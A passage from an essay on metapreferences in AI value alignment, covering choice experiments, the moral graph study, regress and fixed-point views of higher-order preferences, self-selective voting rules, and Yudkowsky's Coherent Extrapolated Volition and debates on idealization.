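An older experiment had suggested that such disagreement was common. It concerned independence and used a puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais. In the best-known version, a person first chooses between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. She then chooses between an 11 percent chance of $1 million and a 10 percent chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second.

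That breaks the rule because in each case the two options have an 89 percent chance of the same result and differ in the same way in the other 11 percent. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose own theory includes a version of the rule, broke it himself, then changed his answer and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais thought the original answers were reasonable. Someone who gives up a certain million for a gamble and gets nothing will feel terrible, while someone who loses a long shot will hardly notice.

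In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people such choices, showed each person an argument for the position they had not taken, and let them choose again. Breaking the rule remained the most common response. The sample was small and the money was imaginary, but Bayle and colleagues report that recent experiments with much larger samples have confirmed the result.

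The designs differ in ways that could explain why the Ohio students changed their choices to fit the rules more often. They had accepted the rule before they broke it, and the screen then showed them the conflict. Slovic and Tversky's participants read an argument from the experimenters, and those who had followed the rule read an argument for breaking it. The Ohio students were given no such argument. But the two studies' results for independence are similar. The Ohio students changed their choices to follow that rule in only a third of conflicts, and their high overall rate comes largely from simpler rules that Slovic and Tversky did not test.

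### Did people change their choices because they wanted the rule?

A participant may change her lottery choices because she wants to follow the rule, or because she has been told on a screen that a rule called for different choices. The opposite rules help separate these explanations, since almost nobody has a good reason to want them. In the Ohio laboratory, people who had accepted an opposite rule and then broken it changed their choices to fit it in 20 percent of conflicts, and dropped it in 35 percent. They were clearly less willing to change their choices to fit a silly rule than a sensible one.

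The difference disappeared when Nielsen and Rehbeck tested independence online with 500 people. Participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31 percent of conflicts, and to fit its opposite in 31 percent. Those who scored below average on a test of careful thinking were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence (36 percent) as to drop the rule (17 percent). Among those who scored above average, 27 percent changed their choices and 30 percent dropped the rule. If people usually changed their choices because careful thought supported the rule, we would expect the higher scorers to do so more often than the lower scorers.

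Bayle and colleagues also reanalyzed the laboratory data. The original analysis had pooled all the conflicts, which gave extra weight to people who broke many rules and to rules tested with more lotteries. After correcting for this, they found that people changed their choices to fit a standard rule more readily than to fit its opposite for only two rules, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. This result may understate people's willingness to follow the consistency rule. Participants changed their choices in four out of five conflicts with that rule, but they faced only seven conflicts with its opposite, too few for a fair comparison.

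Their online experiment tested the rule about irrelevant alternatives again, with a preregistered analysis plan. People who had broken the rule after accepting it corrected 21 percent of their violations on average, compared with 7 percent for the opposite rule. By the same measure, the Ohio students had corrected about 71 percent and 17 percent. The online participants still corrected a larger share of violations for the rule than for its opposite, but they left most violations uncorrected.

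Herweg and colleagues suspected that the Ohio experiment had made the rules look better than they were. A sensible rule looks especially sensible beside an absurd one, and nothing in the original display suggested why anybody might want to break it. They therefore left out the opposite rules and displayed the lotteries in a way that made potential regrets visible. In one choice, the computer drew one of four events:

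| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries offer a 20 percent chance of €30. The first has a 42 percent chance of €9 and the second has a 38 percent chance, so dominance favours the first. But if the last event occurs, someone who took the first lottery gets nothing and can see that the second would have paid €30. A person who hates that kind of regret might knowingly take the second.

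About a quarter of the response patterns in Bonn showed clearly whether someone had broken a rule by mistake or on purpose. In 30 percent of these, the person ended up accepting the rule and correcting their choices. In the other 70 percent, the person kept breaking the rule and ended up rejecting it. But the 70 percent includes people who had declined the rule from the beginning, and they had no conflict between their choices and their metapreferences for the experiment to settle. The result therefore suggests that fewer people held these metapreferences than the Ohio experiment implied, and is weaker evidence of how often a metapreference loses to a choice.

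### Judging which value is wiser

An AI that advises people will face harder questions than which lottery to prefer. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, asked 500 people, representative of the United States in age, sex and politics, how a chatbot should respond in contested cases. In one of the three, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent wants a ten-year-old to behave properly and do his homework.

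The language model GPT-4 interviewed each participant about the values the chatbot should follow. If participants offered a slogan, it asked what they pay attention to when they make such choices themselves, or what a person they admire would pay attention to. Some participants first wanted the chatbot to tell the girl not to have an abortion because of the Bible. On reflection, they mentioned considerations such as whether the girl could talk to trusted mentors with more life experience. Each participant's answers became a short description of a value, which the participant could edit until satisfied.

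GPT-4 then wrote stories about fictional people who move from one value to another, and participants judged whether the person in the story had become wiser. For example, they considered it wiser to help users put their own understanding into words than to give them a list of different viewpoints. When a majority agreed that one value was wiser than another, the researchers drew an arrow from the less wise value to the wiser one. The resulting *moral graph* had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. 89 percent of participants thought it was fair even if their own value was not judged the wisest.

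Some of this agreement comes from changing the question. People who disagree about whether the girl should have an abortion can still agree that a chatbot should help her find someone wise to talk to. That agreement is useful for designing a chatbot, but it doesn't settle their disagreement about abortion. The researchers regard many conflicts of values as illusory, because one side has stated a slogan instead of a value or because the two values belong in different situations. They left out the conflicts they could not resolve, about 4 percent.

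It is less clear whether judging one value wiser than another expresses a metapreference. Klingefjord and colleagues say that a person considers a new value wiser than an old one in some context if, once she has learned to choose by the new value, she no longer needs the old one. The new value may clarify what was important about the old one, or balance it against other things that matter. Her judgment sounds like a metapreference because it is about which of the two values she should live by.

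However, participants were judging somebody else's change of values. A participant can think a character in a story grew wiser by becoming more forgiving without wanting to become more forgiving herself. Her reasons may also be entirely first-order, as Watson would expect. For example, she may think it wiser to help users express their own thoughts only because she believes they make better decisions that way.

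The stories are also a problem, because the researchers had GPT-4 write them to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that this makes the method vulnerable to the model's biases. A participant who says yes may agree with the values or may merely find the story convincing. Researchers could test this by having GPT-4 write an equally good story about someone whose values change in the opposite direction, and seeing whether people agree with that too.

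The way the researchers counted the judgments also affected which values ranked highest. They mainly used PageRank, which lets judgments add up along a chain. If some people judge A wiser than B and others judge D wiser than A, D gets credit for both. A value called "Informed Autonomy", which came from a woman who had considered an abortion, rose to the top under this method as more people took part. When the researchers counted only direct votes, it slipped slightly.

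*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by a larger group that includes all three researchers, treats the moral graph as an alternative to metapreferences. It discusses several ways of repairing models that represent people only by their preferences, including metapreferences and preferences corrected for bias. The group argues that these additions expose the problem more than they solve it, because somebody has to decide which preferences count as distorted, and that can't be determined from the preferences themselves. They would represent the reasons for a value along with the value. Someone torn between honesty and tact might find that both serve respect for the person she is talking to, and that this shared reason explains when each should come first.

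The proposal explains more than a bare ranking does. If the person who values honesty and tact reports only that she wants honesty to win, an AI doesn't learn what to do when honesty would humiliate someone. If it knows that she values honesty out of respect, it can work out that she might want honesty to be gentle. But someone still has to judge whether respect is the more comprehensive value, and a person who prizes bluntness may think that order is backwards.

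Edelman and colleagues contrast the moral graph with voting, in which values compete like preferences. But each arrow in the graph records which of two values a majority judged wiser, so the graph still relies on voting. If Huck Finn's neighbours had used this method, and GPT-4 had written them a story about a boy who learns to put respect for property above pity, most of them would have said that the boy had become wiser.

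### Whether people have metapreferences, keep them and act on them

People will express a metapreference when offered one, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that they already had it. In the online experiment on irrelevant alternatives, 78 percent accepted the rule and 51 percent accepted its opposite. At least 29 percent therefore accepted both, although nobody can follow both in the same choice. Even those who accepted only the sensible rule may have done so because they expected it to pick what they would have picked anyway. In that case, they were predicting their preferences rather than saying what they wanted them to be. The smoker's metapreference is different, since she knows that her craving conflicts with it.

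The Ohio experiment also offers some evidence of what people do when their higher-level preferences conflict. Participants who had accepted both a rule and its opposite saw the two side by side and could drop either. Seventy percent dropped exactly one, and nearly nine in ten of those dropped the absurd one. The experimenters didn't ask for a third-order preference, and participants probably didn't need one, because they could choose by looking at what each rule would have them do.

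Once people have accepted a rule, they rarely give it up because their own choices break it. The Ohio students kept the rule in at least 84 percent of conflicts, counting those where they changed nothing. But whether people accept a rule in the first place seems to depend on how and where researchers ask. In Ohio, 82 percent accepted branch independence, compared with only 40 percent in Bonn. Acceptance was also lower in Bonn for transitivity (68 percent versus 83) and dominance (83 percent versus 90). The Bonn experimenters described the rules more precisely and called them "choice assistants" instead of "decision rules", so wording may matter here as it did for liposuction. But the two groups were different students in different countries, so a proper test would put both wordings to the same people.

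Whether a metapreference settles a conflict probably depends on how strong the opposing preference is. One participant in the online independence experiment changed all the choices that broke the rule to fit it, and remarked that these "were the ones that troubled me most to choose". Someone who can hardly decide between two lotteries loses little by letting a rule decide for her. In the example with the coloured lotteries, a participant who switched from grey to black to satisfy her rule would have given up 40 cents in average winnings. But a smoker who follows her metapreference has to get through the evening without a cigarette, and will still crave one the next day.

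## What happens when metapreferences conflict or refer to themselves?

A person can be as torn about how to settle a conflict as she is about the conflict itself. Suppose the musician with small children has to decide whether to accept a long tour. She thinks she should go by what she concludes after a month of reflection. But she also thinks that people who reflect for a month can talk themselves into anything, and that she should go by how she feels on the morning she would have to leave. She will favour the tour after reflecting, but want to stay at home when that morning comes. She now has two conflicting metapreferences, and may be torn again over which to follow. A friend who tells her to decide in whatever way is best doesn't help, because she doesn't know which way is best. A divided committee would have the same problem if it were told to use the best voting procedure to choose the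 best voting procedure.

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock met this regress in 1962 when they asked how a society should choose its constitution. Any rule for choosing rules raises a further question: "How is the rule itself chosen?" As Barbera and Jackson (2000) recount in *Choosing How to Choose*, the two then avoided the problem and concentrated on unanimous consent. The musician can't rely on unanimous consent, because her own preferences conflict. Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) similarly argue in *The self-unalignment problem* that simple attempts to make AI systems take metapreferences into account only move the conflict up a level, where several stable combinations of preferences and metapreferences compete.

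### Stopping after a few levels

Nobody has infinitely many levels of preference. Most people find a third-order wish hard to understand at first, and few have ever formed a fifth-order one. An AI could therefore record only the levels a person has. If she has made what Frankfurt calls a decisive commitment, one that "resounds" through the higher levels, she has nothing to add at those levels.

The musician has made no such commitment. Her highest-level preferences are split between reflection and feeling, so stopping there does not settle the conflict. The AI could follow the stronger of the two metapreferences, but it could already have compared the strength of her wish to tour with that of her wish to stay.

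The number of levels of preference a person has is also partly accidental. She may have stopped at the second because she was interrupted, and talking with a philosopher might lead her to a third that reverses it. An AI that copied her levels exactly would also copy the effect of the interruption. This would matter less if further levels would have changed little.

### Corrections that shrink

On what we can call the *patch* view, a higher-order preference corrects the levels below it, and these corrections soon become too small to matter. Suppose the bacon lover gives her liking for bacon a weight of 0.6. She then decides that cravings should count for less, and lowers it by 0.3. On further thought she finds this puritanical and restores half of what she took away. Then she suspects herself of making excuses, and removes half of what she restored. The weight goes from 0.6 to 0.3, 0.45 and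 0.375, and if she continues this way it settles at 0.4.

In general, if the first correction is c, and each later level undoes a fraction r of the correction before it, the corrections add up to

c − rc + r²c − r³c + … = c / (1 + r),

provided that r is less than 1. Here c is −0.3 and r is 0.5, so the total is −0.2. The table compares this case with two others in which she reacts more strongly against her previous thought:

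| Highest level consulted | Undoes half | Undoes all | Undoes one and a half times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Third | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Fourth | 0.375 | 0.3 | 0.075 |
| Fifth | 0.4125 | 0.6 | 1.0875 |
| In the long run | settles at 0.4 | alternates for ever | swings ever more widely |

In the first case, an AI can safely stop early because the weight at the fourth level is only 0.025 away from the final weight. In the second case, the weight depends entirely on whether the AI stops at an odd or an even level.

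Higher-level preferences can also reinforce one another too much. If at each level she approves of the last correction and adds another half its size, the corrections are −0.3, −0.15, −0.075 and so on. They add up to −0.6, which removes her liking for bacon entirely, although she didn't want that at any level.

So the patch view works if people react more mildly at each higher level of preference. They often do, since it is hard to feel strongly about a fourth-order wish. But the bacon lover might decide that disapproving of her appetites is a hang-up she got from her mother and that she should ignore it, which cancels the whole correction. Then she might decide that talk of hang-ups is what people always say when they want to eat bacon, and restore the correction. Both thoughts are familiar, and being at a higher level doesn't make either one weaker.

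A practical advantage of the patch view is that the higher levels need not work like the lower ones. When someone is asked what she would do if she were kinder, she can usually answer at once. She consults the rough picture she already has of a kind person, rather than imagining years of moral growth. An AI could use such pictures as ready-made corrections, though some will be clichés.

### Looking for a fixed point

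The *generator* view starts from the fact that one mind produces all the levels. If the bacon lover has a settled way of reacting to any weight someone proposes, the AI can look for a weight she would leave alone instead of climbing from level to level. Mathematicians call this a *fixed point*, an input that a rule returns unchanged. For example, the fixed point of cosine is about 0.739, which a calculator set to radians will approach from any starting number if you press the cosine key repeatedly.

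In the first column of the table, the bacon lover wants to replace any weight x with 0.6 − x/2. The fixed point satisfies x = 0.6 − x/2, which gives 0.4, the same answer as before. In the second column she replaces x with 0.9 − x, so 0.6 becomes 0.3, 0.3 becomes 0.6, and she never settles by climbing. This rule still has a fixed point, at 0.45, and the rule in the third column has one at 0.48. The generator view therefore gives an answer in cases where the patch view gives none.

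It is less clear that she should accept the answer. In the story about her mother, she thinks either that her disapproval of bacon is a hang-up or that it is sound. She never thinks that it is half a hang-up, so she doesn't hold a weight of 0.45 at any level. A rule that turns every number from 0 to 1 into a number in that range must have a fixed point if it has no jumps, but people's reactions can jump. If she really switches between the two opinions, she might answer 0.3 to any proposal of 0.45 or more and 0.6 to anything lower, and then no weight satisfies her.

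Other people have too many fixed points. Take again the person whose egoism and utilitarianism, at 0.5 each, fully unendorse each other. If we look for a fixed point, the two weights have to satisfy

e = max(0, 0.5 − u) and u = max(0, 0.5 − e).

If egoism and utilitarianism start out equally strong, any two weights that add up to 0.5 are a fixed point. She could be a pure egoist, a pure utilitarian or anything in between, and on reflection would want no change, so looking for a fixed point doesn't settle the conflict. If egoism starts at 0.6 and utilitarianism at 0.4, the only fixed point has egoism at 0.6 and utilitarianism at zero, whereas Armstrong's averaging over orders left utilitarianism with 0.2. A slightly stronger principle therefore gets all the weight, which would surprise someone who leaned only a little towards egoism.

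Kulveit and Hadshar suspect that people have many fixed points, possibly infinitely many. Steiner compares a person's changes to her own preferences to water running downhill. The water may collect in a nearby lake, where she is still recognisably herself but a little more consistent. Or it may reach the ocean, a dull state in which many different people would end up and which preserves hardly anything of where they began. A nearby fixed point therefore seems safer than a distant one. But Steiner also points out that people change in jumps. A textbook that makes someone cleverer may change her metapreferences in ways unrelated to its subject, and then it is hard to say which fixed points are near her.

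In *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* (2015), Armstrong objected to relying on stability at all. A person who is making her morality consistent stops when she no longer feels any urge to change it, so at the end "the morality judges itself". Her original values start the process but play no part in deciding when it ends. Mistakes along the way also tend to end it too soon. Armstrong imagines someone trying to reconcile preserving human cultures with individual freedom, which is difficult. If she drops one of the two through confusion or tiredness, making her remaining values consistent becomes easy. She is unlikely to return to the value she dropped, because none of those that remain would make her miss it.

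### When the regress provably ends

Philosophers who study uncertainty about norms face the same kind of regress. A person may be unsure how to choose between risky options, then unsure what to do given that uncertainty, and so on. One theorem gives conditions under which each option still ends up with a single value. The person must take only a finite number of theories seriously. Each theory must give an answer in every case, and its answers must vary continuously. She must use the same theories at every level, with the same confidence in each. When the theories disagree about an option, she must place its value strictly between the lowest and highest values they give.

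Suppose a bet pays 0 or 1 with equal chances. Someone is evenly divided between a theory that values a bet at its average payoff and a more cautious theory that takes the midpoint between the average and the worst payoff. The theories value the bet at 1/2 and 1/4. She then applies both theories to this disagreement and gets 3/8 and 5/16. The next step gives 11/32 and 21/64, and the two figures converge on 1/3. The bet is therefore as good as a guaranteed payment of 1/3. Stopping at any level would not have given her this answer, because at every level one theory values the bet at more than 1/3 and the other at less.

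The last condition matters most, and it explains the table. When the bacon lover undoes half of each correction, every new weight falls strictly between the previous two, so the range keeps narrowing. When she undoes all of each correction, the new weight equals an earlier one, so the range doesn't narrow.

Even a little confidence in an uncompromising theory can determine her choice. Suppose that at every level she gives 1 percent of her confidence to a theory that values each option by its worst result, and the rest to the theory that goes by averages. A 99 percent chance of winning 1 then loses a little value at each level until nothing is left, so she prefers a certain payment of 0.0001. Similarly, someone who is relaxed about most things but has a slight anxious tendency to favour the strictest advice will end up living by that advice if she gives the tendency some weight at every level.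 If the person choosing between the payments also has some confidence in a theory that looks only at the best result, the range never narrows.

It's doubtful that the theorem applies to preferences. It concerns someone who thinks there is a correct answer but is unsure what it is, so a value between two estimates is a sensible guess for her. The bacon lover isn't estimating how much bacon ought to count, so if she has two wishes about it, she may have no reason to want the midpoint. Many people also treat the levels differently, and will compromise about food but not about whether honesty is open to compromise. Mathematicians can drop the conditions about jumps and about treating levels alike, but only if the person continues past all the finite levels into a further series of infinite ones, which doesn't describe someone who has only two or three.

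### Rules that choose themselves

We could also ask whether each method for combining preferences would choose itself. Economists have studied this question for voting rules, and their results apply to a single person if we treat her preferences as the voters.

Suppose voters rank voting rules only by the winners they would produce. A rule is *self-selective* if it picks itself when the voters use it to choose among the rules. Koray and Slinko, in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, give an example with 19 voters, four candidates and four well-known rules. Each rule elects a different candidate, and each picks itself when the voters use it to choose among the four rules. If a person's preferences conflicted in the way these voters' preferences do, all four methods of settling the conflict would select themselves, but each would recommend a different life.

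A harder test compares a rule with every possible rival, and almost no rule passes it. Koray and Slinko show how the Borda count fails. This rule gives candidates points for their places in each voter's ranking. Suppose two voters rank five candidates in the order a, b, c, d, e, and a third ranks them e, b, c, d, a. With four points for first place and none for last, b gets 9 points and a gets 8, so b wins. A rival rule that makes the first voter a dictator would elect a. The first two voters prefer that result, so if all three use the Borda count to choose between the two rules, the dictatorship wins by two votes to one.

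Koray proved in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems* (2000) that the problem is general. The theorem covers choices among three or more options, made by rules that treat all options alike and pick any option that every voter ranks first. The only such rules that choose themselves over every rival are dictatorships. For the smoker, a dictatorship would be a method that always followed the same one of her preferences, such as her craving, and ignored the rest.

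This is less alarming for one person than it sounds. Koray's rules use only the order in which voters rank the options, whereas Armstrong's synthesis uses weights, so a strong preference can outweigh two weak ones. People may also care about a method for its own sake. Someone might refuse to let one craving determine everything she does, even if she liked the results. Finally, the test compares each rule with rivals that nobody would seriously consider. Koray and Slinko tried excluding rules that sometimes pick a wasteful option, meaning one that every voter ranks below the same alternative. Only one more kind of rule then passed, which picks a chosen voter's least favorite option among those that aren't wasteful.

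Barbera and Jackson use a milder test in which the existing rule has an advantage. A society adopts a change if at least s of its members vote for it, and the rule is *self-stable* if no other threshold can get the s votes needed to replace it. Even so, some societies have no self-stable rule. In one example with five members, three want a threshold of two votes, one wants three, and one wants four. If the threshold is two, the last two members have enough votes to raise it to three. If it is three, the other three members can lower it to two again. Higher thresholds don't last either, so the society goes back and forth between two and three, like the bacon lover who undoes each correction completely.

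Other societies have several self-stable rules. In a society of 16 members, where five almost always oppose change and eleven almost always want it, thresholds of 6, 12, 13 and 14 are all self-stable, so the rule the society ends up with depends on the one it starts with.

A society can avoid the instability by making its voting rule harder to change than its ordinary laws. Barbera and Jackson prove that deciding ordinary matters by simple majority and requiring unanimity to change the voting rule is always stable, because at least one member will object to raising the threshold and at least one to lowering it. In California, by contrast, local school bonds needed a two-thirds majority until 2000, but voters could change that requirement by a simple majority. That year, 53.4 percent voted to reduce it to 55 percent.

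A person can do something similar. The musician could adopt the policy of reflecting for a month before any big decision, and resolve to give it up only when no part of her objects. That would stop her from changing methods every time she packed for a trip. But it assumes she already has a method to protect, when she is still choosing between two, and the same resolution would make either one equally secure. Barbera and Jackson say they want to know which constitutions survive, not which are better. They also note that a society could have a further rule for amending its amendment rule, and so on. Their model in effect uses one amendment rule at all the higher levels, which ends the regress by assumption.

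### Metapreferences that apply to themselves

Some metapreferences cause problems when applied to themselves, even if they conflict with no others. For example, "Simple metapreferences should be penalized" is itself a simple metapreference. Suppose a person initially gives it a weight of 0.4, and it subtracts its current weight from the initial weight of every simple metapreference. Applied to itself, it falls to 0. It then penalizes nothing, so its weight returns to 0.4 and the cycle repeats. A weight of 0.2 would be consistent, since 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, but applying the rule repeatedly from 0.4 never reaches it. The opposite metapreference, that the person's values should be simple, is also simple. If it starts at 0.4 and adds its current weight to the initial weight of everything simple, it grows to 0.8, then 1.2, and so on without limit.

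In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, Armstrong assumes that no value endorses itself. This stops both calculations and sensibly prevents a value from gaining weight by approving of itself. But it also exempts the penalty from its own rule, so the penalty keeps its full weight of 0.4 while every other simple metapreference loses weight. Sometimes a person means her opinion to apply to itself, as when she says "I shouldn't trust my sweeping opinions, including this one." If the AI ignores "including this one," it treats her as more certain than she is.

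The assumption is also easy to get around. If she states the penalty in two wordings, each applies to the other and neither counts as referring to itself. Averaging over orders then leaves each version with 0.2. Sorting metapreferences into levels, so that each applies only to those below it, would prevent the circle. But a metapreference about all simple metapreferences, at any level, would have to be on a level below its own. The AI can put it at the top, where nothing applies to it, or narrow it to a claim she didn't make.

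Neither remedy helps with preferences about the final result as a whole. Armstrong mentions that some total utilitarians, who think the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, strongly prefer a morality that is 100 percent total utilitarian to one that is 99.99 percent so. A weighted sum is good at giving most people most of what they want, but these people care about the last hundredth of a percent. The AI also can't assess this preference while it is still combining the parts, because the preference concerns a result that doesn't exist yet.

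Many people dislike being told what they want, and would reject an AI's account of their values because an AI produced it. No account is a fixed point for such a person, since announcing one makes her prefer another. Armstrong isn't sure how to resolve this, or how much it matters. If the person would object equally to every account, her objection doesn't favour any of them, and the AI might as well ignore it. If she would object to some less than to others, the AI can count that as one consideration among many. But she may be objecting to being told, rather than to the account itself. A teenager who rejects every bedtime her parents suggest might go to bed at ten every night if they left the choice to her.

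## Does asking what people would want on reflection avoid the circle?

The musician who can't decide how to decide could ask what she would want if she knew more and had thought for longer. She might no longer be torn if she knew how her children would take her absence, and whether people in her position usually regret following their reflections or their feelings. Philosophers call this *idealization*, which means replacing a person's actual attitudes with those she would have under better conditions. If her idealized metapreferences agreed with one another, an AI could follow them and ignore the regress of levels. But somebody has to say which conditions are better, and people disagree about that too.

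### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal of this kind in AI alignment is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He imagines a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is to take box A but his *volition* is for box B, because he would ask for B if he knew where the diamond was. A friend who knows where the diamond is doesn't help Fred by handing him box A.

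Yudkowsky wants an AI to do the same for humanity. It would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were "more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It would act where these extrapolated wishes converge and support one another.

Metapreferences enter Yudkowsky's proposal through the condition that we be more the people we wished we were. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve. He says he is doing it because Steve hurts others, but this is a rationalization, and his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would have the AI predict what Fred would think if he had less hatred. If that Fred would be horrified by the plan, his volition does not include the murder. Harriet's malice towards her co-worker would presumably disappear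 in the same way.

Yudkowsky adds that the AI should extrapolate and interpret people's wishes in the way they want it to. Before working out what Fred's volition favours, it should work out which of his desires he would want it to take into account. It may also rewrite or replace its method if people would prefer a different one.

These additions create a circle, because the AI needs a method for finding out what Fred wants before it can find out how he wants his wishes extrapolated. Yudkowsky accepts this. "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum," he writes, so the programmers have to supply a first method that works well enough to find a better one. He also warns that a method doesn't extrapolate anyone's volition just because its designers say so. For example, they could imagine Fred replaced by a potted plant and interpret the waving of its leaves as his wishes. Yudkowsky thinks Fred would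 object to that, and he surely would, but only because we are asking the present Fred and not the plant.

The proposal includes some protection against bad extrapolations. Yudkowsky uses *spread* for how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wish is, *muddle* for how far it contradicts itself, and *distance* for how hard it would be to explain to her present self. A wish to be better can reduce spread or increase it. If someone hasn't decided what kind of person she wants to become, that one uncertainty may affect millions of her later choices. The musician is in roughly this position.

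As spread, muddle and distance grow, the AI should become reluctant to act, and more reluctant to promote things than to prevent them. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the AI should call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

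### Why defer to someone who doesn't exist?

Some philosophers think they haven't yet heard a good enough reason to take the first step, from actual to idealized wishes. David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) challenges, among others, *subjectivists* about well-being, who hold that things are good for a person because she wants them. Most of them mean what she would want if she were well informed, rather than what she wants now, and Enoch asks what justifies that change.

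Enoch compares a person's desires to a watch, in an argument that David Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) sets out and then replies to. We put fresh batteries in a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows, and a working watch is more likely to be right. If the time were whatever the watch showed, any reading would be correct and we would have no reason to change the batteries. Subjectivists think that desires make things good, so they can't justify improving the desires by saying that better ones are more accurate. They could point out that improved desires give more plausible results, but Enoch thinks this makes the improvement look ad hoc. He exempts subjectivists who openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value.

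Sobel replies with a test of which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. A careful experimenter would have the taster rinse her mouth between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order in case toothpaste affects the first taste. These precautions help her find out what each flavour is really like, and we can see why they help without first deciding which flavour she ought to prefer. Sobel says that a desire based on a false picture is, in a sense, a desire for the option as she imagines it rather than the one she would get. Subjectivists can therefore ask for accurate information without supposing that anything is good independently of what people want.

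Enoch also argues that subjectivists should stick to actual desires, because they want a person's good to be something she herself cares about. Sobel thinks informed desires meet this aim better. A visitor who asks locals where to eat doesn't regard the preferences she will form from their answers as alien, though she may well regard some of her present desires that way, as the smoker does her craving.

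Enoch replied to Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Dale Dorsey thinks both sides have overlooked that idealization can play very different roles in a subjectivist theory. In *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, Jurjako (2026) defends idealization against Regan Reitsma, who prefers to rely on actual desires. In Reitsma's example, a man wants a gin and tonic but has been handed something else. His actual desire already explains why he shouldn't drink what he was handed. If he thought carefully about dishonest waiters, he might become so suspicious that he never wanted to drink in a bar again, but it's hard to see why that should affect what he has reason to do tonight.

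Jurjako answers that the idealized person is supposed to advise the actual person, not replace him. He borrows a case from the philosopher Michael Smith about a squash player much like Watson's, who has lost badly and wants to hit his opponent with his racket. A calm version of this man would walk over and shake hands. But if the angry man tried that, he might hit his opponent once he got close. The calm version would therefore advise him to leave the court. An adviser can take account of the actual man's temper, just as he can take account of his wish for gin.

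Sobel's reply seems right, and it is enough to justify giving Fred box B, but it supports only one of Yudkowsky's conditions. People need accurate information to want an option as it really is, but they don't need to be kinder, more consistent or closer to the people they wish they were. The musician has been on tour and has spent many evenings with her children. She may know what both are really like and still want both.

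Sobel acknowledges that accurate information also has limits. He once argued that nobody could compare all her possible first kisses by experiencing each one, because after a few she could no longer experience another as someone who had never been kissed.

### Knowing everything and still being torn

Suppose an AI could give the musician all the information there is. Choosing full information as the idealization is the most promising way to avoid relying on her own attitudes, because it seems to favour none of them. Once she has every fact, she can't be holding back in case she learns something new.

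Full information would correct any mistakes about how to get what she wants. But if she can't work out from everything she knows now how many concerts are worth one missed birthday, it isn't clear what kind of further fact would help. Even if she learned exactly how happy each choice would make her and everyone else, she would still have to decide how much happiness matters compared with music.

The order in which she learns things may matter too. Suppose she gives her career and her family equal weight, 0.5 each, and then reads two memoirs. One is by a great violinist, and moves the weight on her career halfway to 1. The other is by a woman who gave up the stage for her children, and moves it halfway to 0. If she reads the violinist's memoir first, the weight on her career goes from 0.5 to 0.75 and then to 0.375, so she ends up favouring her family. If she reads it second, the weight goes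 from 0.5 to 0.25 and then to 0.625, so she ends up favouring her career.

However many times she rereads the two books, the weight ends up close to 1/3 if she finishes with the mother and close to 2/3 if she finishes with the violinist. By contrast, if she used the rules of probability to work out an ordinary fact, such as how likely the tour was to sell out, she would get the same answer whichever report she read first. Learning about values might work like that, but much of what changes people's values depends on accidents of timing, such as whom they met at twenty.

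Some information may also change a person in a way she has reason to fear. A novel might contain no false statements or bad arguments but still turn most of its readers into egoists. If a fully informed version of a committed altruist would have read it, that version is probably an egoist. The altruist could say that the novel corrupts people or that it shows them something she has missed, and no fact about the novel settles which is right.

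A person who knew everything would need a mind so much larger than ours that we might not understand anything she said. She might also be a poor guide to what we want, just as an ant that knew all of physics would no longer be much of a guide to what ants want. Humans are closer to such a mind than ants are, but perhaps not close enough. Yudkowsky's measure of distance is meant to address this problem, and it implies that the better informed the adviser is, the less the AI should rely on her positive advice.

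People who think information isn't enough usually add conditions, such as that the idealized person be calm, have a vivid imagination, or consist of many copies who debate and vote. Each condition needs a defence. A calm person may judge insults more fairly than an angry one, but she may underestimate an injustice. The copies need rules for debating and voting, and the choice of rules can decide who wins.

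One suggestion is to use the standards of reasoning that work in science, where we can check the results. Scientists often prefer simple theories, so perhaps we should prefer simple values. But if simple theories do well in science, it is because the world is often simple in the relevant way. We have no comparable reason to think that what a person wants should be simple.

### Asking the person how to reflect

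The AI could instead let the musician choose the conditions. If she trusts long walks, quiet rooms and the advice of older musicians, it would predict what she would want after plenty of each. The advantage is that this doesn't rely on anyone else's idea of good reflection. Like the rest of her metapreferences, her views about reflection may conflict, but let us suppose they don't.

People can be wrong about how to reflect, and an approach that takes the procedure from their actual attitudes can't account for that. A man might think the right way to settle any moral question is to consult his father's diaries and avoid anyone who criticises them. On this approach, whatever he concludes from the diaries is by definition what he ought to value. His friends could object that he would trust the diaries less if he knew what his father had left out, but then they would no longer be relying on his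 actual attitudes about how to reflect.

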